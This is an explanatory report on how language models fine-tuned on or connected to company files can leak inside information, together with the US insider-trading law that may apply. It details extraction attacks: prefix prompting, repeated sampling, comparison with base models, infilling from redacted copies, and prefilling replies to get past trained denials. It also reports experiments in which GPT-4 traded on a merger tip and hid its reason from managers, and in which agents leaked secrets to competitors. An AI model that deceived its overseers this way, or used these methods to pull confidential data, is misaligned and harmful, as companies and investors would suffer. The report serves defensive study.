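# How language models can leak a company's inside information, and who may be liable

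## Inside information, tips and the ways company documents reach a model

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Companies adapt these models to their own work by training them further on internal documents or by connecting them to software that searches company files. Some of those files contain facts that would move a share price, such as an unannounced merger or a bad quarter. A model with access to the files may include such a fact in an answer to someone outside the company, who can then trade shares before other investors know.

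US insider trading law grew out of cases about people who traded on inside information or disclosed it. As of July 2026, no reported case had addressed insider trading by or through an AI model, according to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden by Michael, Griswold and colleagues. Any view of who would be liable therefore rests on older cases. The evidence that models leak information comes from laboratory experiments and from incidents in products that companies use.

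Such a model usually involves two companies. The provider makes or hosts it, and the deployer uses the model with its own documents and decides who may query it.

Shares in Alder, an invented company, trade at $30. Alder has secretly agreed to be bought at $42 a share, and the deal will be announced in nine days. An outside user, meaning anyone who can query a model or read its output but has no right to the underlying information, asks a model about Alder. If the answer reveals the deal, the user could buy at $30 and gain up to $12 a share, or 40%, when the news comes out.

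### Material and non-public

Lawyers call a fact like the $42 price material non-public information, or MNPI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took its tests for "material" and "non-public" from court decisions. Its *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) treats a fact as material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder in deciding whether to invest. In other words, a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. A fact is non-public if nobody has spread it in a way that makes it available to investors generally. An answer in one user's chat window would hardly count as spreading it, even if any other investor could have typed the same question.

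The materiality of a planned merger is hard to judge because the deal may fall through. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued Basic Incorporated because they had sold their stock after the company publicly denied being in merger talks. It issued three such denials before its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Basic argued that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule and told courts to weigh both the probability that the deal will happen and its magnitude for the company. It also agreed with an earlier judge that a buyout is the most important event in a small company's life, "to-wit, its death", so news of one can become material early.

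For example, suppose Alder's shares would stay at $30 without a deal and rise to $42 with one. A share is then worth about 30 + 12p dollars to someone who knows of the talks and puts the chance of a deal at p. Even if p is 25%, that is $33, or 10% above the market price. Alder has already agreed to the sale, so its secret would probably have counted as material even under the rule Basic proposed.

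A model may also reveal a fact in fragments, with a closing date in one answer and a price in another. The SEC's position is that a company cannot make a material fact immaterial by breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. But a company may release a truly immaterial piece even if, unknown to the company, an analyst can combine it with other information to work out something material. Fragments from a model could fit either case.

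### Tippers and tippees

Possessing MNPI is not an offence in itself. Michael and colleagues write that insider trading under US law requires buying or selling securities on the basis of MNPI, in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with scienter (a guilty state of mind). Company insiders owe this duty to their shareholders. Manabat explains in *Artificial Insider* that the Supreme Court extended liability in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) to outsiders who breach a duty to the source of the information. O'Hagan, a law firm partner, traded on news of a planned takeover bid, although he did not work on the deal.

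A tipper is the person who passes on inside information, and a tippee is the person who receives it. If Alder's finance chief tells a friend about the $42 price and the friend buys shares, the finance chief is the tipper and the friend is the tippee. Both may be liable, even though the finance chief never traded, if the tip meets conditions that include a personal benefit to the tipper.

### Leaks that nobody chose

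When a model gives the same fact to the same friend, there is no tipper. The leak is unwitting because nobody chose to disclose the fact. The engineer who assembled the training files may have wanted better first drafts of contracts, and the employee who saved the merger memo in a shared folder may have wanted colleagues on the deal to find it. "Unwitting" describes only the disclosing side, and the outside user may have asked out of curiosity or may have been trying to find secrets. Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that models can leak confidential data during routine work such as drafting emails, as well as under deliberate attack.

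Some well-known experiments concern a different problem, in which the model itself chose a forbidden action. Manabat describes two. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio under pressure to perform, then sent it a tip about a coming merger and a warning not to trade on it. The model sometimes traded anyway and hid the reason from its managers. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested 16 models as email agents at invented companies. Many of them sent secrets to a competitor at least some of the time when their assigned goals conflicted with the company's. Both teams built their scenarios to provoke misconduct, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. An Alder leak can happen without such a choice, once the information has reached the model.

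### Fine-tuning

Inside information can enter a model through fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of documents. A model consists largely of weights, often billions of numbers that determine how probable each next word is, given the words before it. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the words that come next in the company's documents more probable. Formally, it looks for the weights Φ that maximise the sum of log P_Φ(y_t | x, y_<t) over all positions t in all training examples, where x is the prompt, y_t is the next word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word) and y_<t is the answer so far. If a memo in the training set reads "the board has accepted $42 a share", training tends to make "$42" a more likely continuation of text about Alder's board.

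Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less. The weights of one layer form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), so that the layer works as if its weights were W₀ + BA. The number r, called the rank, can be very small. In GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, d and k can both be 12,288. A matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while at rank 4, B and A together have about 98,000. Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB.

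*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews later comparisons, which gave mixed results. LoRA came close to full fine-tuning on six classification tasks, but at ranks 16 and 64 it fell short on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Even a small adapter (the trained B and A matrices) is much larger than the text of a secret. As plain text, 35 MB would hold roughly six million words, so a small file size alone doesn't guarantee that a sentence about a merger has left no trace.

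Fine-tuning spreads the information across many of the model's weights, and no single weight corresponds to the Alder memo. Anyone the deployer lets use the model can query those weights. Alder's file system may let only six people open the merger folder, but the weights contain no record of who had permission to read what. Bhatt and colleagues write that a model trained on several departments' files without access controls "effectively flattens internal data silos". They add that a model can leak restricted content by paraphrasing it as well as by quoting it.

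Deleting the memo afterwards does not remove its effect on the model. Microsoft says that a model made with Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a company's own files, stays the same if someone deletes or changes the original data. The product also makes snapshot copies of the files that users select and may keep them for up to two years, according to the Microsoft notice in itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning*. If an administrator deletes the whole tuned agent, Microsoft also deletes the fine-tuned model and the snapshots. LoRA makes it easy in principle to remove all the fine-tuning at once, since subtracting BA from the combined weights gives back the original weights, W₀.

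Removing one memo from a model while keeping the rest is much harder. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should be reserved for methods that produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data to be forgotten. They note that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models. Many methods called unlearning only suppress the answer, and users have often recovered the "forgotten" content by rewording the question or asking in another language. With nine days to go, Alder's reliable option would be to withdraw the model and fine-tune a clean copy of the base model without the memo.

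Some providers have recently cut back their fine-tuning services. OpenAI began closing its self-serve service to new work in stages on May 7, 2026, but will run existing fine-tuned models until it retires their base models. According to the notice in itelio's *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, Microsoft has temporarily withdrawn the tuning option for several kinds of Copilot agent, but agents that already use fine-tuned models continue to run. Companies can still fine-tune models in other ways, for example by using Microsoft's cloud service to tune open models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

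### Retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a document store and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. In the email assistant that Bhatt and colleagues describe, the software first converts each message and attachment into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the user types a request, the software converts that too, finds the k stored items whose embeddings are closest to it, and places them ahead of the request in the prompt. The model then answers from the combined text. A question about Alder's plans can retrieve the merger memo even if the user never mentioned a merger.

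The memo stays in the document store and its index. A passage from it is added to the model's context window only for the current answer. The context window is all the text available to the model while it writes. Anyone with access to the assistant can trigger a search, so secrecy depends on the checks around the search. According to *Permit* (2026), retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems often control access by filtering the retrieved documents or by redacting sensitive fields in the final output.

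Those checks have to consider who will read the assistant's output as well as who asks for it. An Alder employee who is allowed to read the memo might ask the assistant to draft a reply to a supplier and not notice that the draft includes a detail from the memo. Banks and law firms face a further difficulty because they hold many companies' secrets at once. Michael and colleagues warn of "cross-deal contamination" when AI agents put data from several active deals into a shared knowledge base.

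A memo is easier to delete from a retrieval system than from a fine-tuned model. Once an administrator removes it from both the store and the index, later searches cannot find it, though saved answers and logs may still contain parts of it.

### Text placed directly in the prompt

People also put company information into prompts by hand. An Alder lawyer might paste the merger agreement into an assistant to get a summary. A developer might write standing instructions telling the chatbot on Alder's website not to discuss the $42 offer before the announcement. The model can normally access the pasted agreement only in that one conversation, but the standing instructions put the secret in the chatbot's context window every time a visitor asks a question.

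The weights do not change in either case, but copies of the text can remain on the provider's servers. When a company uses OpenAI's models through the API, the interface for software developers, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. These logs may include prompts and responses. Some features also need to store data. The developer can keep the secret out of the next answer by editing the instructions, but the logged copy stays until the provider deletes it.

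### An employee's upload to a public chatbot

Employees also put documents into chatbots their company has not approved. Manabat cites a survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI at work, but only 22% relied exclusively on their employer's tools. In separate research, 38% of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools.

The uploaded text is first stored in the employee's chat history on the provider's servers, where other users cannot ordinarily query it. Exposure is much wider if the provider trains a later model on the chat, because that model may be open to the public. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. By default, it does not train on data from its business products or its API. Under Anthropic's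 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), individual Claude users choose whether to allow training. Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if they allow it and for 30 days if they do not. These terms do not apply to its commercial services.

If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic will leave it out of future training, but the deletion does not affect a model that has already trained on it. The policy tracker ConductAtlas reads OpenAI's privacy policy as also exempting some content from deletion requests, if OpenAI has already de-identified it and separated it from the user's account for training. De-identification protects the person who typed the text, but it can leave Alder's name and the price in place.

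This route is less dangerous for Alder than for other companies because a provider would have only nine days to collect the chat, train a model on it and release that model before the secret stopped being sensitive. A plan for a product launch two years away would stay sensitive long enough that it could leak this way.

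## Models fine-tuned on company email: what can be extracted word for word

A model fine-tuned on company documents can store exact strings from them in its weights (memorization), and an outside user may be able to recover those strings by querying the model (extraction). Many experiments on this use the emails of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001 and whose internal mail became public during a federal investigation. Researchers have recovered from about 1% to 94% of the Enron phone numbers they looked for, depending on the set-up.

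### Why training stores exact strings

Fine-tuning makes each next token of the training text more probable. For most tokens, learning a general pattern is enough to do this. For example, "regards" is likely after "kind" in anyone's email. The digits of a phone number or a negotiated price follow no such pattern, so training can raise their probability only by changing the weights in a way that is specific to that string. Training reinforces this change each time the string is repeated.

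The probability that a model produces a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose that, after "the board has accepted", a model fine-tuned on the Alder memo assigns a probability of 0.9 to "$", 0.6 to "42" and 0.95 each to "a" and "share". The probability of "$42 a share" is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 49%. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, the model would produce the phrase every time.

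Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, explain why. Greedy decoding must select any token with a probability above 0.5, because no other token can be more likely. Training loss for a token is −log p, so this threshold corresponds to a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A low average loss over a passage doesn't guarantee recall, because an error on one hard token can change the rest of the output. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on random text, a single position accounted for 28% of the first errors. In the Alder memo, the hard token is "42". If the model gives it a probability of 0.30 and gives "40" 0.35, greedy decoding produces a fluent sentence with the wrong price.

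### How researchers measure extraction

Researchers usually test for memorization by splitting a training example in two, giving the model the first part, called the prefix, and checking whether greedy decoding reproduces the second part exactly. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, also consider how common the string is in the training data. Following earlier work, they call a string k-eidetic memorized if it can be extracted and appears in at most k training examples. Extraction is more worrying when k is low, because a phone number that appears in only one email is probably private, while a greeting that appears in thousands is not.

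A single greedy test can miss strings that ordinary users would eventually see, because chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore accounts for repeated attempts. If each independent sample has probability q of producing a string, the string appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 1% and n = 100, that is about 63%. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves the formula for the number of samples needed to reach a chosen probability p, which is at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q). At q = 1%, a 95% chance of extracting the string requires 299 samples.

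The true string would appear about once on average among 100 such samples, so the outsider still has to pick it out. Membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data, can help. Its simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Researchers often use AUROC to report how well a score works. In extraction tests, this is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

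### Phone numbers from Enron email

Research on extraction from fine-tuned models is fairly recent. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) traces it to two studies. In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods on GPT-2, and in 2024, Zeng and colleagues found that the training task also affects the extraction rate.

In December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues published an experiment similar to what a company might do. They added 2,000 target emails, each containing a phone number, to a background corpus of 14,500 Enron emails. Half of the targets appeared once in the training set, and the rest two to five times. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B, using LoRA at rank 16 for three epochs (passes through the data). They attacked each model by giving it the email text that came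 before the number and using greedy decoding. An extraction counted only if every digit matched.

| Copies in the training set | Numbers tested | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 250 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 250 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 250 | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 250 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

With 250 numbers in each group, the small dip for Llama between three and four copies could easily be chance. The first row matters most for a company because it implies that a fact in only one email can be recovered. However, training ran for three epochs, so the model trained three times on even a number with only one copy.

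Al Sahili and colleagues give no leakage rate for the models before fine-tuning. Those models may already have trained on some of the same emails, since the Enron collection has been public for years. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested other models both before and after fine-tuning. One of them, LLaDA-8B, correctly filled in 0.3% of masked Enron phone numbers before and 28.9% after, so most of the leakage in the table probably comes from fine-tuning too.

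An outside user who receives a number can't tell from the text whether it is right. The probability the model assigned to its answer was a good guide, separating correct from incorrect numbers with an AUROC of 0.906 for Llama and 0.913 for Qwen. More elaborate membership tests did little better. Someone deciding whether to buy shares would want this kind of check. It requires access to token probabilities, which is common. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, looked at 14 model-hosting services and found that all but one either supplied these probabilities or planned to.

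### Repetition and the strength of training

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, placed 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set for the same Llama model, with between one and 50 copies of each. When they again gave the model the preceding text, they recovered 16.4% of the items that appeared five times, compared with 73.6% in the Enron experiment. The rate rose to 64.4% at ten copies and 94.7% at 20.

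Both teams used rank-16 LoRA and three epochs, but Noor and colleagues used one twentieth the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. They also averaged each update over 64 examples instead of four, so their model received far fewer updates per example. The data differed too, so the gap can't be attributed to one setting. Still, the gap suggests that a company's training settings may matter about as much as the number of copies of a secret.

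Some models also leak more than others under identical settings. When each secret appeared ten times in the training data, Noor and colleagues extracted 88.1% of the secrets from Google's Gemma-2-2B and almost none from Gemma-3-1B, which reached 61.7% only at 50 copies. To confirm that repetition was the cause, they retrained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 secrets at each number of copies. The share extracted rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at 50. They recovered nothing from any of the four models after training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example, but the models became worse at their tasks.

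Longer passages are harder to extract than phone numbers. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments from 2024 in which models memorized text word for word only after a substantial number of repetitions. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B for one epoch on a million short sequences at a time, then gave it 50-token prefixes and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. It did so for 4.59% of the Enron sequences but only 0.015% of sequences from general web text. These figures exclude anything the model could already recite before fine-tuning.

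Email is much more prone to word-for-word extraction than web text, partly because people forward it and companies attach the same headers and disclaimers to every message. Borkar and colleagues found that memorized sequences usually shared more text with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other sequences that were equally easy for the model to learn. For Pythia on Enron, this difference appeared only when they counted shared runs of 32 tokens. Much of the 4.59% may therefore be boilerplate that would be useless to a trader. But replies and forwards also copy anything confidential in the thread, so a deal price quoted at the bottom of 20 replies would appear in the training set at least 20 times.

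Borkar and colleagues could also predict which sequences a model would memorize before training it. They took the untuned model, made one small training step on a single sequence, and measured how far the loss on that sequence fell, then undid the step before testing the next one. A classifier using these measurements, along with how predictable and compressible each text was, reached an AUROC of 0.985 on Enron. On a set of computer code, removing the riskiest 10% of sequences cut memorization from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% left it at 3.65%. A company could screen its files this way before fine-tuning. However, the classifier's labels count only exact 50-token continuations as memorized, so the model could still leak a two-digit price from a memo that passed the screen.

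### Secrets that appear only in the input

In the phone-number experiments, the model was trained to produce the secret. Many companies fine-tune differently, for example by showing the model a contract and training it to output a category, such as "lease" or "loan". According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), in supervised fine-tuning on chat examples, the training software computes the loss only on the answer and uses the input as context. A price in the contract then influences the weights only so far as it helps predict the category.

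Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuned models leak sensitive information from their training inputs. In one test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B to sort about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages into 52 types. They then gave the model the text before each person's name and checked whether the name came next. The fine-tuned model produced 3,601 correct names, only slightly more than the 3,402 produced by the untuned model. The number of different names fell slightly, from 1,758 to 1,720. The model could probably work out most of the names from the text it was given, for instance when a document had already mentioned the person. This is a good reason to distrust any extraction rate reported without a figure for the untuned model.

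Their results on real hospital records were also low. After fine-tuning on 26,306 discharge summaries, the same attack recovered one name, as it had before fine-tuning. When the researchers supplied the first letter of each name, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but both totals covered only 15 different people. The attack recovered more names when any patient's name in the dataset counted as a success, whether or not it belonged in that record. The number of different names then rose from 719 to 1,334.

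How often a name occurred in these records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness to the task matter more than repetition. The task in this dataset was to write a follow-up plan, and the headers didn't help with that. If that explanation is right, a model trained to draft deal memos is a much greater risk for Alder than one trained to file them, even if both are trained on the same documents.

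### Adapter size and model size

Even a small LoRA adapter can store a secret, and Xu and colleagues measured how much exact text adapters can hold in practice. In one test, they trained two 8-billion-weight models on a list of names and phone numbers, then asked for the number that went with each name. With standard fine-tuning, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B recalled 0.5% of the numbers exactly, rank 16 recalled 37.8%, and rank 64 recalled 59.3%. Qwen3-8B recalled 84.8% at rank 16 and all of the numbers at rank 64.

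They also fitted a formula for ΔL, the amount by which an adapter reduces loss: ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b. The rank is r, the length of the text in tokens is ℓ, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Under this formula, a higher rank improves storage, with diminishing returns if α is below 1, and longer texts are harder to store.

Xu and colleagues were trying to make the model memorize, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect. When Szep and colleagues raised the rank eightfold on their hospital data, they extracted no more names in total, although the names were more varied. A low rank may limit how much a model can store if a company trains it hard on a long list of facts. But it does little to protect a single price in a memo, because a short string needs almost none of the capacity.

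Evidence on how model size affects memorization is mixed. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The memorization rate grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the dataset, so a model ten times larger memorized 2.5 to 6.8 times as much. If that trend continued to 70 billion weights, a size that companies can also fine-tune, the rate would be roughly two to four times the rate at 14 billion. The exponents are imprecise because they were fitted to only five model sizes.

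Salerno and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned the StarCoder2 code models on 20,000 Java files. The smaller models leaked more of the fine-tuning data than the larger ones. Salerno's team trained for three epochs, while Borkar and colleagues trained for one. This might explain part of the disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested it. Szep and colleagues' results were mixed. Larger models produced more names even without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the count in models with 8 to 12 billion weights. None of these experiments tested the much larger commercial models, so their rates should not be assumed to apply to products built on those models.

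### What the attacker already has to know

Almost all of these rates assume that the attacker has the exact text that came before the secret. Szep and colleagues found that extraction succeeded much more often when they lengthened this prefix from 25 to 50 tokens. An outsider would rarely have 50 tokens of a confidential memo, and extraction is much harder without them.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B on a public set of instructions and answers, then gave it 10,000 of the training instructions. None of its responses matched the training answer exactly. For 100 of those instructions, they then supplied the true answer up to each point and asked only for the next token. The model was right 83% of the time, partly because any competent model can guess many of the words in an answer. This result still shows why long quotations fail, since after one wrong token the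 model continues from its own mistake. If each token had an independent 83% chance of being right, a run of ten would succeed about 16% of the time and a run of 20 about 2%.

The researchers designed an attack to get round this. Their software tries the second most probable token wherever the fine-tuned model gave its chosen token a probability below 0.8. It also generates alternatives from an untuned model and uses the difference between the two sets to choose the most likely training text. In tests on code and mathematics data, this improved reconstruction by an average of about 10% over simply asking the model. The gain is modest, and the attack still assumes that the outsider knows at least part of the instruction or the answer.

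Wang and Asokan consider an attacker who obtains a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps through a court-ordered release, and uses the text on both sides of each redaction to recover the secret. They tested diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. After five epochs of fine-tuning on 10,000 Enron emails, LLaDA-8B revealed 16.3% of email addresses when given only the text before each address, and 40.5% when given the redacted email on both sides. For another diffusion model, Dream-7B, the same change raised the rate from 2.9% to 10.8%. With a fixed 50-token prefix that might end well before the secret, LLaDA's rate was under 2%.

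An ordinary left-to-right model was no safer. Llama-2-7B, trained on the same emails, reproduced 35.9% of addresses when given only the preceding text. This rose to about 50% when the researchers sampled 16 candidates and kept the one that best fitted the text on both sides. Anyone who has a redacted Alder term sheet and can query a model trained on the original should be able to attempt something similar. Wang and Asokan also trained LLaDA further on general instructions, as a company might do before releasing a model. Email addresses became harder to extract, but phone numbers mostly did not.

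### From phone numbers to Alder's price

The Alder price is easier for an outside user to extract than a phone number in some ways and harder in others. It is short, so the model has to get only one or two tokens right. The sentence around it is also easier to guess than the text of a private email, because merger agreements and board resolutions follow standard wording. Much of that wording appears in other companies' public filings, and an outsider could fill in Alder's name. A real deal would also generate drafts, board papers and long email threads, which could easily bring the number of copies of the price into the range where Noor and colleagues recovered most of their secrets.

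But those same files would also contain the offers Alder turned down. If the buyer had opened at $36 and moved to $39 before agreeing on $42, all three figures would follow nearly the same words. The model would split its probability among them, and the earlier bids might appear in the files more often than the final one. None of these experiments included several possible values for the same secret.

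A correct answer is also weaker evidence of memorization when the secret is a price, because a price is easier to guess than, say, a ten-digit phone number, which a model is very unlikely to get right by luck. With Alder trading at $30, a plausible takeover price might be any whole number of dollars from $33 to $45, so a model that had never trained on the memo could output "$42" about one time in 13. A prompt such as "Alder's board has accepted an offer of $" can also lead any model to supply a number, whether or not a deal exists. The prompt already assumes that there is a deal, which is a more valuable secret than the price.

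An outsider could address that problem by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public base model. If the fine-tuned model gives "42" a probability of 70% and the base model gives it 5%, the difference must come from the company's training data or how it was used. The outsider could also try the same sentence with the names of similar companies that are not for sale. Li and colleagues' attack relies on a similar comparison. This method takes some skill and access to token probabilities, so it is more plausible for a determined trader than for someone who happens to ask about Alder. A casual user is more likely to learn of the deal from a paraphrase, which exact-match tests do not count.

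It is unknown whether any of this would work on real deal documents. A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that put deal terms or unpublished earnings in a fine-tuning set and then tried to extract them. Szep and colleagues used synthetic financial documents, and in their main test they tried to extract people's names. *Profit Mirage* (2025) examines leakage in financial models and reports that InvestLM, which was fine-tuned on financial data, had memorized specific market events. Those events were already public, and the concern was that remembering them makes a trading model look better in tests on past data than it would in a live market.

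## Facts learned in fine-tuning that come out without quotation

A model fine-tuned on the Alder merger memo could give a trader a useful hint about the merger without quoting the memo. If the trader asks "is Alder a good buy?", the model might answer "yes, there could be a takeover premium", even if none of those words appear in an Alder document, where the untuned model would have answered "fairly priced".

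Such a shift can happen because fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses to write everything else about Alder. If the training files often mention Alder near "premium" and "closing conditions", those ideas become more likely to appear in other text about the company, including a list of reasons to buy its shares.

Something similar already happens with public information. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested how well Llama-3.3-70B predicted next-day share returns from news headlines. Its predictions were stronger for periods it was more likely to recall from its training data, and this advantage disappeared for 2024, after that data ended. A second test, on companies' capital spending, showed the same pattern. Nobody had asked the model to recall anything. But it had learned those outcomes from an enormous amount of public text, and a few merger memos would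 influence it much less.

### Planted facts and indirect questions

Researchers study how far a new fact spreads by planting false facts that a model is unlikely to have learned elsewhere. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, another language model writes thousands of articles, reports and textbook passages that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each.

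One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked the model for smart-oven code, safety protocols for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They used a second model to classify each answer as fitting the false version or the true one. The answers mostly fitted the false version, except where the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. Telling the model that its recent training had included something false made little difference.

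The Alder deal most resembles the planted events dated after the model's original training data ended, because nothing in that data contradicted them. The results for these events are harder to interpret because they were plausible enough that the untuned model often gave answers consistent with them too.

Some models included the planted fact in answers to questions that didn't ask about it directly. Slocum and colleagues trained one on the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous backing from the US drug regulator. When they asked how the regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model's answer used Relyvrio as an example and included its supposed results. Such answers were much more common when they trained on the synthetic documents alone than when they mixed in web pages. A company that fine-tunes on a narrow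 set of deal files is therefore more exposed to this kind of leak than one that trains on a broad mixture.

### Working out a deal from scattered hints

Before fine-tuning, Alder might remove every document that mentions the merger. The remaining files could still include a retention plan for senior staff, a ban on share dealing by directors and a series of invoices from takeover lawyers. A human analyst who saw all three would suspect a deal.

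Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can make this kind of inference during training. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on statements of their distance and direction from other cities, all at least 2,000 km away. None of the 5,045 examples for each hidden city gave its real name. When the researchers asked which city a name stood for, the models were right 56% of the time on average. The models also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

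GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task when it was given up to 200 of the same statements in a prompt and not allowed to write out its reasoning, so the models had probably worked out the cities during fine-tuning. Companies often give deals code names, and a model might link "Project Birch" to Alder in the way it linked City 50337 to Paris.

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this in realistic settings. The training sets in their experiments contained little except hints, while most of a company's files are irrelevant to any one secret. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which they compared the two, and both models are now old. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on company files.

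### How many documents it takes

These results may not apply to Alder, mainly because the experiments repeated each fact so many times. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per fact, and the models usually learned the planted facts at between 2,000 and 10,000. At about 500 tokens each, that is one to five million tokens on a single claim. A real deal may appear in only a few dozen or a few hundred files.

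Other work also suggests that a handful of mentions is not enough for a model to learn a fact. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers trained small models from scratch on invented facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rare facts remain hard to learn even with substantial fine-tuning.

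Varied training text can make up for some of this. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Repetition mostly taught the models to recite, while varied examples helped them apply the fact to new questions. Slocum and colleagues found the same with 40,000 documents. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description could answer direct questions but did much worse on indirect ones. Deal files are already varied, since the same price appears in board papers, financing models and a draft press release.

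A simple fact may also need far fewer examples. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 examples in which the assistant's advice always suited a user of one gender, plus at least ten times as much unrelated chat. No example stated the gender, but the model learned to answer accordingly. "Alder is for sale" is also a yes-or-no fact, but the researchers chose all 500 questions so that the answer depended on the user's gender.

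If only a few dozen documents contain the inside information, a model may be able to complete a sentence from the Alder memo and still give the same opinion of the shares as before. The Enron experiments showed that ten or 20 copies can be enough for a model to reproduce exact strings. Its opinion seems more likely to change when the information appears throughout thousands of files, as a steady fall in orders would.

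### Training the model to keep quiet

Alder could also train its model to deny any knowledge of a deal. Cywiński and colleagues trained their gender model this way, and it denied knowing the user's gender when they asked directly. Its advice still fitted the user's gender, so anyone who asked ordinary questions had a chance of guessing it.

The most effective way to get past the model's denials was to write the beginning of its reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A related method was to have the model write the user's next message. These methods let a smaller model guess the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings, although in one of those the secret was a gender, which a blind guess gets right half the time. They mostly failed in the third setting, where the secret was a single word, until the researchers combined them with other methods, such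 as asking for the word in another language. The guessing model was also told in advance what kind of secret to look for.

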